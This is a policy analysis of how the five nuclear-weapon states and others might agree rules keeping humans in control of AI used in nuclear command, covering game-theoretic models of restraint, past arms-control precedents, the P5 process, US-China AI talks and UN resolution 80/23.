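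Daley writes about monitoring the large computing centres that train advanced AI. Such monitoring would help little with nuclear command, since a program that merges radar tracks may need only modest equipment. But his point about uncertainty still applies. If the five states insist on proof, they will probably get no rule, so they need to know how much confidence is enough.

### How much trust does restraint need?

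Suppose two rivals each choose whether to automate part of nuclear command or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Own country restrains** | 4 | 1 |
| **Own country automates** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best for both rivals because neither has to fear the other's software. The worst result for either is to hold back while the other automates.

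If the rival chooses restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as automation when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ ½.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If two countries trust each other, both will show restraint and neither will want to change. Without that trust, both will automate and get 2 each, although they would prefer the 4 that comes from mutual restraint. A little information about a rival can therefore change which choice looks better. If a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is restrained, automation looks slightly better (an expected payoff of 2.4 against 2.2). At 60%, restraint looks slightly better (2.8 against 2.6).

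Now suppose that automating against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it gives a military advantage. Automation is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is one point more than restraint for any *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even proof that the rival is restrained doesn't make restraint the better choice, because a state does best by automating when its rival doesn't.

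Only the risk of getting caught could change this calculation. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating with probability *d* and automates in response, so the cheat gets 2 instead of 5. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 if *d* is above one third. Monitoring could therefore work even if it missed more than half of all violations, provided it found the others quickly. Even a one-third chance of detection may still be unrealistic for secret software. The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system into service in the 1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993, although intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

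### Which uses are like a stag hunt?

A rule against letting AI decide on a launch is the easiest to keep, because leaders want that power for themselves. According to AI Frontiers, this is why Biden and Xi could agree so easily. A leader who automated the decision would lose personal authority and risk an accidental war to gain a few minutes. Some leaders might prefer to keep control even if they knew a rival had automated. In the table, their payoff for restraining alone would be higher than 2, so they would not need to trust their rivals.

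Such a rule would change little while no leader wanted to do what it forbids, so the objection that it is worthless is partly right. But a government doesn't know what its rival's next leader will want, or what the rival's generals are recommending. The rival's public commitment gives it some reason not to prepare for the worst.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to independent checks on AI warnings. A government benefits from catching its own false alarms whatever its rivals do, and it also benefits if they catch theirs.

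A dead hand is harder to classify. It offers little to a state with submarines safely at sea, but a state that fears an attack on its leadership might consider it disastrous to hold back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone were −5 instead of 1, restraint would make sense only if the chance that the rival would also hold back were at least seven in eight. Su and colleagues similarly expect states that feel strategically disadvantaged to accept more of the risks of AI. For a government that hoped to use automation as a threat, the payoffs might be closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

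Software that finds submarines, plans strikes or speeds up conventional operations probably belongs there too, because a country could gain a large advantage by using it alone. In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind may push states to automate more of their nuclear forces. That fear could come from wanting to keep up or from wanting to get ahead. A government that only wants to keep up might hold back if it had good evidence that its rival was doing so, but one that wants to get ahead would not. Rivals would find it hard to tell from outside which kind of government they faced.

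### How norms spread without inspectors

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm can spread among states until it becomes a habit. Campaigners or officials first persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough join, others follow because they want to look respectable, and eventually officials stop debating the norm and take it for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, but added that some states matter more because the norm would fail without them.

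The promise of human control has followed part of this path. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that it spread from the United States to its allies and then to China. Even Russia has since published its own commitment, although Su and colleagues write that it was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared one. More than 60 countries, close to a third of the world's states, have endorsed the 2024 REAIM blueprint, which includes the promise. China and Russia have not, and a norm about nuclear command can't work without them.

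Nina Tannenwald's research on why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is the best-known evidence that a norm can restrain nuclear decisions. Fear of retaliation explains much, but not all, of this record, since the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam. Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed and leaders came to see nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, but it outlasted them even though no inspectors were checking compliance.

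The comparison with the nuclear taboo makes AI norms look stronger than they are, because nobody can hide a nuclear attack, while a leader who breaks a rule about software might never be found out. An AI norm would therefore depend much more on people inside each system, such as the engineers who would have to build the forbidden connection and the officers who would have to work with it. Outsiders can partly follow these people's views in the United States, where generals testify to Congress, but they can learn much less about them in China or Russia.

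Critics of norm theory reply that states keep norms only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Before the Second World War, the major naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first putting the crews in a place of safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The nuclear taboo may also be weaker than it looks. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it spared 20,000 American soldiers.

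Survey answers may not predict a president's decision, but the submarine example is troubling because the navy already had everything it needed to break the rule. The American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would create the same problem. A government could keep its promise for years by leaving the system in manual mode, then switch it to automatic on the first night of a war. A rule against connecting the AI to the launch system at all would be sturdier, because breaking it would require new equipment, testing and training, which take time and involve many people.

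### What earlier promises achieved

Washington and Moscow have some experience with promises that no inspector enforced. In the 1960s their warships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and to warn of dangerous activities. Captains could see whether the other side complied, and the navies reviewed complaints at regular meetings.

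The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, though both sides continued to complain. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, and in 2016 Russian jets flew mock attacks close to an American destroyer in the Baltic. The agreement probably lasted because each navy wanted its own crews to be safe, and because a breach affected one encounter and did not threaten the country's survival.

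In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launched from land or from a submarine. Early-warning satellites would reveal an unannounced launch. Both sides had a strong interest in keeping the promise, since a test mistaken for an attack could have been fatal to either. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

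The detargeting pledges of 1994 are the closest precedent for a promise about AI because they also concerned computer settings. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May, and Britain and Russia made a similar promise. All five nuclear-weapon states declared in 2000 that their nuclear weapons were not aimed at any country, and repeated this in their joint statement of January 2022.

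No one could verify the detargeting pledges, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The wording has lasted three decades, but outsiders can't tell whether states still follow it. The pledges gave almost no evidence of what a rival would do in a crisis, but they may still have had some value, because a missile launched by accident would do far less harm if it were aimed at the open ocean.

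A bare promise of human control is much more like detargeting than like the other two agreements. To make it more like those two, the five states would have to tie it to something others can observe.

### What states could show one another

Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct easier for others to interpret without limiting its weapons. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, found considerable obstacles to a formal arms-control regime for AI. It proposed four types of confidence-building measures: promises to renounce or limit certain uses, shared standards, training for decision-makers, and better lines of communication.

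The measures differ greatly in how much they would prove.

| What a state shows | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What the government is willing to commit to in public | Whether its equipment and procedures match |
| Descriptions of testing | If outsiders can confirm the tests, that a process exists | The results, and whether the tested version is in service |
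| Exercises with foreign observers | That these crews could work without AI on that day | What other crews would do in a real crisis |
| Notices of AI incidents | That the state will admit some faults, if others can compare the notice with what they saw | Faults that nobody outside could detect |
| Exchanges between experts | How specialists understand the terms and the risks | What their governments have installed |

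The United States already discloses a little about its testing. It conducts simulated launches of its Minuteman missiles twice a year but keeps the performance data classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The analysis also notes that AI would need reliability measures beyond those in the existing testing framework. Washington could publish what it measures without publishing the results. Rivals would then know that the United States was testing for the right faults, but not whether it had found any.

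Exercises would be more persuasive, but Shanahan considers them insufficient even for a government studying its own forces, because no simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis. A foreign observer would see far less of an exercise than the government running it.

Incident notices help only if they reach the people who need them. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. A notice about faulty AI could also fail to reach the right people, so the five states would need to practise sending and receiving such notices.

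Su and colleagues also suggest longer-term steps, including exchanging test results for advanced models and setting up joint data centres and centres that handle AI incidents. The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. National fail-safe reviews could supply some of the material. Rivals would have to decide how far to trust an auditor chosen by the other government.

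The easier it is for a cheat to imitate one of these measures, the less the measure should raise a government's trust. Suppose a government starts with a 40% belief that its rival is restrained. A published promise barely changes this, because a rival that was secretly automating would publish one too. An exercise in which crews work without AI is harder to fake. If a restrained rival would complete it convincingly nine times in ten, and an automating rival six times in ten, a successful exercise raises the belief to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.36) = 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 60%.

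These figures are invented, but they show how evidence well short of proof could move two countries past the halfway point in the stag hunt, though such evidence would not help them in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Crawford's code of conduct

In June 2025 a law professor proposed putting many such commitments into one document (University of Sydney, *Global code urged to prevent nuclear launch errors amid AI threats*, 2025). *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026) updates the proposal and sets out 15 draft rules for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The code would be non-binding because Crawford thinks governments have become reluctant to sign security treaties and are too secretive about NC3 to accept a treaty on how they organize it.

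The first six rules set out existing legal obligations. For example, states must train nuclear personnel in the law of armed conflict and make sure they know their duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders. The other nine recommend good practices, such as using secure hotlines, keeping nuclear communications separate from those of conventional forces, not attacking a rival's NC3 in reprisal, and keeping humans in the decision chain so that a launch decision is never left to AI.

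Crawford's model is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which states announce missile and space launches in advance and make annual declarations about their policies. It has 144 subscribing states, including France, Russia, Britain and the United States but not China. This record is good evidence that nuclear-armed states will join a voluntary code, but weaker evidence that they would keep one about software. Other countries can detect a missile launch and compare it with the announcement, while they would have little way to check a declaration about software.

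Some of the draft rules would also require much more than restraint with AI. Crawford wants at least two authorised people to agree to any launch decision, but an American president needs nobody's consent. The rule on separate communications conflicts with a Pentagon strategy to integrate NC3 into a common command network for all the armed forces. The rule on AI is far easier to accept, partly because a leader could comply with it and still approve a machine's recommendation without checking it.

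The last rule calls for a body to monitor compliance. Such a body could confirm that a hotline works or that a state has published its training requirements, but it would have no obvious way to check the rule on AI. It could ask each state for an annual declaration, as the Hague code does, listing the functions from which the state excludes AI. A government could lie, but a false statement about a particular function would be riskier than a false promise of human control, because every engineer and officer who worked on that function would know it was untrue.

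## Can the five states lead this conversation, and in which forum?

The five states could negotiate a code like Crawford's in a forum they already have, the "P5 process", where their nuclear policy officials meet privately to explain their doctrines to one another. The officials kept meeting at a lower level after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but they have achieved little. Since September 2026 the United States has also announced two narrower sets of talks without Britain or France, one with China about advanced AI and the other with China and Russia about nuclear risks.

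### How the P5 process works

In February 2008, Britain's defence secretary proposed the first meeting, which the five held in London in September 2009, according to documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026). They take turns as chair, or coordinator, usually for about a year. Russia's turn ended in 2024, China followed, and Britain took over in September 2025. France has chaired since September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026).

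The chair convenes the meetings and proposes subjects but cannot impose them, because the five act by consensus. Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state who chairs the board of the Arms Control Association, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that long arguments over dates, venues, agendas and rank have given governments an excuse to do less. The five also settle the substance of their contacts only immediately beforehand, according to the Russian ambassador Andrey Belousov in Sputnik's *Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC During 2026* (2026).

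The process has produced one thing that bears directly on AI, a glossary of key nuclear terms. The five set up a working group to write it in 2011, agreed a work plan under China's leadership in 2012, and published it in 2015. Defining mostly decades-old terms took them about four years, even though relations between them were far better than they are now.

The five states' best-known text is the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022), which their leaders issued on 3 January 2022. Undersecretaries and deputy ministers had prepared it at a meeting in December 2021. Its central sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The leaders also called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". They added that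 nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war. Countryman recalls that each of the five insisted on extra text that diluted the original sentence. They would probably insist on similar additions to a sentence about AI.

About seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and senior contacts almost stopped. Officials two ranks lower kept meeting, though less often, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. According to Countryman, these were the only meaningful contacts between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts over the next three years, and some participants found them more substantive than the senior meetings. The process seems to have lost more authority than expertise, because these officials could work on definitions but only their superiors could commit a government to a rule.

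### What the five discussed in 2026

Governments publish very little about these meetings. China's summary of the December 2024 meeting in Dubai mentions a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines. By the 2026 NPT conference, Britain had convened two meetings, which it said covered doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce that risk. Countryman had urged Britain to hold nine or ten a year. Writing for the European Leadership Network in 2026, he described the recent consultations as infrequent, lower-level and almost without visible accomplishments.

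The five held another unannounced meeting in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. Several diplomats anonymously confirmed the talks in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) and said the aim was to better understand one another's doctrines and postures. As of that November report, no government had described the content or outcome, so it is not publicly known whether they discussed AI.

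The clearest hint is a list of subjects that France's foreign minister wanted the five to take up this year: measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and talks on strategic stability. AI is not on the list, though it would fit under the first item. In March 2025 Countryman had proposed AI in nuclear command and control as a separate subject. He wanted all five to adopt the principle that Biden and Xi had affirmed and then put it into practice. There is no public sign that they have started.

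Relations were poor that week. At a public event on 8 October, the US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw repeated accusations that China and Russia had conducted secret nuclear tests. Several diplomatic observers called the presentation "confrontational". A government that believes its rivals have cheated on a test ban, which seismologists can at least partly monitor, has little reason to trust their assurances about software, which is harder to monitor.

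But the meetings also give rivals an opportunity to talk separately. China dropped its formal nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, but it can attend a five-power meeting without appearing to reward Washington. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, relaying CNN, reports that technical nuclear talks between the two countries resumed in 2026, mainly on the margins of P5 meetings.

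### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would convene by November. Both sides also planned a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

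In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the US-China AI dialogue had been established. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The article mentions no session, and whether the November exchange took place remains unconfirmed.

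Bessent's wording is encouraging but not specific to nuclear weapons. The dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the treasury secretary speaks for it, so the American side may include few people who know how a warning centre works.

The incident channel is closer to nuclear command. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. None of the experts expects broad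 agreement on governing AI. Chris McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. Their four-point declaration, published in full in the Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, production of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The fourth reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

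The presidents named no date, chair or agenda for this dialogue. Putin told reporters that they had set no ambitious goal and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’*. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the text useful but "woefully insufficient". He notes that it is weaker than the 2022 statement, in which the five also endorsed the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He adds that the same three states already discuss nuclear risks in the P5 process.

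Kimball is right about the text, but he may undervalue China's signature. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect Beijing to join three-way talks, as TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* reported. Xi was still resisting talks on a three-way agreement in September, but in Shenzhen he accepted a three-way dialogue. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observes that his statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. He may have changed his position because the dialogue is about risks rather than numbers of weapons. AI in nuclear command is also a question of risk, and China would not have to give up any warheads to agree that a person must check every warning.

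### Britain and France outside the room

If the three largest nuclear powers settled the rules on AI among themselves, Britain and France would lose their say over the wording. Three-power talks would probably begin with the narrower promise that China has accepted, and only one participant would have promised human control over actions "informing" the decision, compared with three in five-power talks. Britain also hosts one of the radars in the American warning network, and would have to accept whatever Washington agreed about the software that processes the data.

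According to the European Council on Foreign Relations analysis *From declaration to feasibility*, the two countries also have good reason to fear that Washington would make concessions on Ukraine in return for Russian cooperation.

Britain and France would gain something by staying out. Both have been reluctant to join multilateral arms-control talks outside the P5 process because their arsenals are comparatively small, while Russia has pressed for their inclusion in any such talks. In a three-power format, nobody could ask them for cuts. They would also be safer if the other three made fewer mistakes with AI, and they would not have had to disclose anything about their own systems.

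ECFR nevertheless suggests that Britain and France join the first practical measures, which would demand little of them and might help to persuade China. One is advance notice of missile launches, which both already give voluntarily under the Hague Code of Conduct. Another is a network of nuclear risk reduction centres, offices staffed around the clock to exchange urgent messages. On 11 September 2001 the American centre used its link to assure Moscow that the US alert was not aimed at Russia. Such a centre could also report that a warning program had failed, which would be particularly useful for Britain and France given their tensions with Russia.

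### Which format suits which task?

| Format | Members | Secrecy | Technical depth | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | All five | High: the October 2026 meeting became known only through anonymous diplomats | Good on doctrine and terms, unproven on AI | Fair for a short statement, poor for detailed rules |
| US–China AI dialogue | Two | Medium: both governments announce the talks but not their content | Potentially good on AI models, probably thin on nuclear warning | Fair for incident notices, but a dispute over Taiwan could end it |
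| US–China–Russia dialogue | Three | Not yet clear | None yet | Fair for repeating principles, unknown beyond that |
| A forum of all nine nuclear-armed states | Nine | Does not exist | Does not exist | Very poor |

A smaller group looks much more likely to agree. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of accepting a given sentence and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is then 64% for two governments, 51% for three, 33% for five and 13% for nine.

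Britain and France, though, are easier to convince than the other three on a sentence about launch decisions, because they have already promised more than it would require. If each has a 98% chance of accepting it, including them lowers the chance of agreement only from 51% to 49%. The same is broadly true of a rule on warnings, since both have promised human control there too. A three-power format may make sense for talks on missile numbers, where Britain and France are reluctant, but on AI it leaves out the two governments most likely to agree.

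Washington and Beijing know the most about advanced AI, so it would be better for them to work out the technical questions together and for the five states to adopt the result. An American official told reporters in Geneva in February 2026 that the P5 was the "next logical, natural step" after separate talks with Russia and China, but he would not commit the United States to any format.

### A realistic agenda

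The five states could start by agreeing on a few terms. China and the United States do not mean the same thing by NC3, and no two governments have agreed on what "human control" requires. A full AI glossary could take as long as the nuclear one did, so the first version should define only "decision to use nuclear weapons", "human control" and "AI", the terms that a joint statement would use. Officials could test the definitions by giving each delegation the same hypothetical case, such as an attack assessment that a language model wrote and an officer read aloud without checking, and having each delegation answer privately whether a human was in control. Where the answers differed, the definition would need more work.

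A joint statement on launch decisions would come next. The easiest wording to agree on is the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed, since the other three have already promised at least as much. A clearer version might be "In each of our countries a human being, and never an AI system, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons." The five would have to resist adding to it. They would also need to send officials as senior as those who negotiated the last statement, which they have not done since 2021.

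Countryman warns that drafting joint statements takes time that participants could spend understanding one another, and he would prefer that meetings not aim to produce one. This is sensible advice for most subjects, but here the governments already agree on the principle, and he includes subjects of near-consensus among those worth a joint text.

The third item is an exchange of national policies. Each state would explain which nuclear functions it bars AI from performing, who approves a new use and how crews practise without the software. This would extend the discussions of doctrine that the five have held since 2009. In 2012 American officials gave their counterparts a tour of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to show how it handled notifications. A host today could similarly demonstrate a warning exercise with simulated data and the AI switched off. Countryman also wants all five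 to conduct fail-safe reviews by a common procedure and publish the results, which would give them more to discuss.

Rules on warning and advice would come last because they touch the most secret systems and because Russia and the United States have the least time for a human check. A serious objection to this order is that AI could do the most damage in warning and advice, and the five states might install the software before diplomats reached those rules. Saltini wanted a moratorium on high-risk models agreed "swiftly", before anyone had finished a framework for judging them.

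The five could meet part of the objection by starting the technical work at once. Saltini proposes that officials discuss human control while outside experts study practical ways to assure it, in what diplomats call track 2. The P5 process has some experience of including outside experts. The European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) recounts that researchers took part in the process's London conference in February 2020. Britain also ran a network of young professionals alongside its recent P5 meetings.

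China could also disrupt the sequence. In its 2025 white paper, it proposed that all five states reduce nuclear risk by pledging never to use nuclear weapons first, and it might refuse to discuss AI unless the others discuss that pledge. With two or three meetings a year, France could probably get through the terms and perhaps a statement before its turn ends around September 2027, but it would have to leave the rest to its successor.

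### India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan

The P5 process leaves out four nuclear-armed states, and some of them have more reason than Britain or France to worry about automation. A ballistic missile could travel between India and Pakistan in minutes, so a rule based on half an hour of warning would be of little use to either.

The official positions of the four other nuclear-armed states deal mainly with who can order the use of nuclear weapons. India announced in January 2003 that only its civilian political leaders, acting through the Nuclear Command Authority, could authorise nuclear retaliation. Pakistan's prime minister chairs a similar body. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on who would order their use. North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically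 and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system.

None of these texts mentions AI. The North Korean wording may describe standing orders to commanders rather than a machine, but either way it comes close to predelegation or a dead hand. A promise by the five states would not apply to North Korea, the only state whose law openly provides for something of this kind.

A forum of all nine would have problems of its own. The five would have to meet North Korea as a fellow nuclear power, which many NPT members would see as a reward for leaving the treaty and building a bomb. Israel could hardly attend without acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons. The five own well over 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, so a rule that only they kept would still cover most of the danger. They could write it so that other states can endorse it later without joining the P5 process. India joined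 the Hague Code of Conduct in a similar way in 2016.

The complaint about legitimacy is harder to answer. When the P5 process began, some non-nuclear-weapon states called it a "cartel" that served to maintain a permanent monopoly. A text on how to command nuclear weapons responsibly could strengthen that impression, because it implies that the five can keep them. The suspicion is reasonable given Kimball's point that more than 15 years of P5 talks have produced nothing tangible on disarmament.

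Countryman replies that most non-nuclear-weapon states welcomed the process, and some still want it to continue. ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who had presided over that year's NPT conference, called continued engagement among the five critical. A state can want the five to avoid an accidental war without accepting their right to the weapons. The five could make that position easier to hold by repeating, in any statement on AI, the commitment to eventual disarmament that they made in 2022 and that Trump, Putin and Xi left out in Shenzhen.

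## How can states without nuclear weapons take part?

A nuclear war among the five would also kill people in countries that have no nuclear weapons. Fallout crosses borders, and smoke from burning cities could damage harvests around the world. Some non-nuclear-weapon states host or help run parts of the American nuclear forces. Germany and Italy store American nuclear bombs, Danish-ruled Greenland has an early-warning radar, and Canada runs NORAD jointly with the United States. An enemy would have reason to destroy such sites early in a war, so the host governments have a strong claim to know how the United States uses AI there.

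States without nuclear weapons can question the five nuclear-weapon states at NPT review conferences, including about what they have done to keep their promise to negotiate disarmament. They also have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, which they used in 2025 to pass the first resolution on AI in nuclear command.

### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December 2025. The resolution has a long preamble and four operative paragraphs, and it is not legally binding.

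In the first paragraph, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This is broader than any promise the five have made. The 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States covers only actions "critical" to informing and executing a decision, while the Assembly's demand covers whole systems, with or without AI. The demand does not define "control" or "oversight". A person could supervise a program that routes thousands of messages an hour, but could not approve each route. Either "control" is meant fairly loosely, or much routine automation already violates the demand.

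The second paragraph urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control. "Operationalizing" is probably the most useful word in the resolution, because it calls for procedures as well as a principle. The paragraph also urges these states to say that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It is unclear what counts as initiating a decision, which is where clarity matters most. When Perimeter passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, it arguably initiated their decision, but Russia could reply that the officers decided. Read literally, the phrase might even cover an automatic alarm that prompts a leader to consider retaliation.

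The same paragraph asks governments to inform "relevant forums" about their measures, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". It is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", so the four nuclear-armed countries outside that NPT category could claim it does not apply to them.

The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures but doesn't specify a forum, so treaty meetings and regional bodies would both qualify. The fourth paragraph put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

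The preamble takes note of the 2024 affirmation by China and the United States and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It also quotes the 2022 promise but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States made it too. The drafters may have doubted that the Trump administration still stood by it, but this is a guess. Another passage lists automation bias among the flaws in training data and algorithm design. Automation bias mainly affects the people who use a system, so a government that followed this wording might check its software for the bias but not its officers.

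### Why supporters of human control voted against it

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and 22 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a commentary by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies.

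RSIS reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China gave a similar reason. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text left out dangers beyond NC3 and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

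The Western complaint is accurate, since the only benefits of AI that the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But it is a weak reason to vote no, because the text does not forbid AI in early warning. A government could use AI to catch false alarms and still comply, as long as it kept people in control. The three governments may have worried more about the breadth of the first paragraph, which would hold them to a stricter standard than the one they chose in 2022. Russia's argument would be stronger if there were any public sign that the five had begun to discuss AI.

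The United States also objects to international rules on military AI more broadly. On the same day, the Assembly passed a companion resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier. Britain, China and France neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text.

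Many American allies abstained on the resolution about AI in nuclear command and control, probably because a vote in favour would have set them against Washington, London and Paris, and a vote against might have looked like a rejection of human control. Another vote that day suggests that their objections were mild. On a resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright, 45 states voted against and 12 abstained. That total of 57 is close to the 53 that withheld support from the AI resolution, but most of the 53 only abstained. If the two groups were largely the same states, as seems likely, a modest change of wording in the AI resolution might win many of them over.

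### The REAIM summits

Governments discussed military AI in several forums outside the UN before the General Assembly first took it up in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The best known of these forums are the REAIM summits on military AI, where wording made a clear difference. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general call for responsible use, which China endorsed.

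The blueprint from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, repeated almost word for word the promise that France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions. All three endorsed this multilateral text a year before they voted against resolution 80/23.

At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the outcome, down from more than 60 countries previously. Britain and France endorsed it, but China and the United States did not. Middle-sized countries can still use REAIM to draft common language, but they would need to take the result to another forum to get China or the United States to consider it.

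### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT's parties discussed AI at their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that several states pressed for stronger language on AI in nuclear command, and that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, added some in his first revision. Most of that language was removed a day before the conference ended.

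| Draft | Wording on human control and AI |
|---|---|
| Initial draft | Refers to keeping human control over nuclear weapons |
| Revision 1, 13 May | Adds the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Revision 2 | Calls for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" |
| Revision 3, 21 May | Mentions only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
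| Revision 4 | Keeps a general reference to such discussions, without human control |

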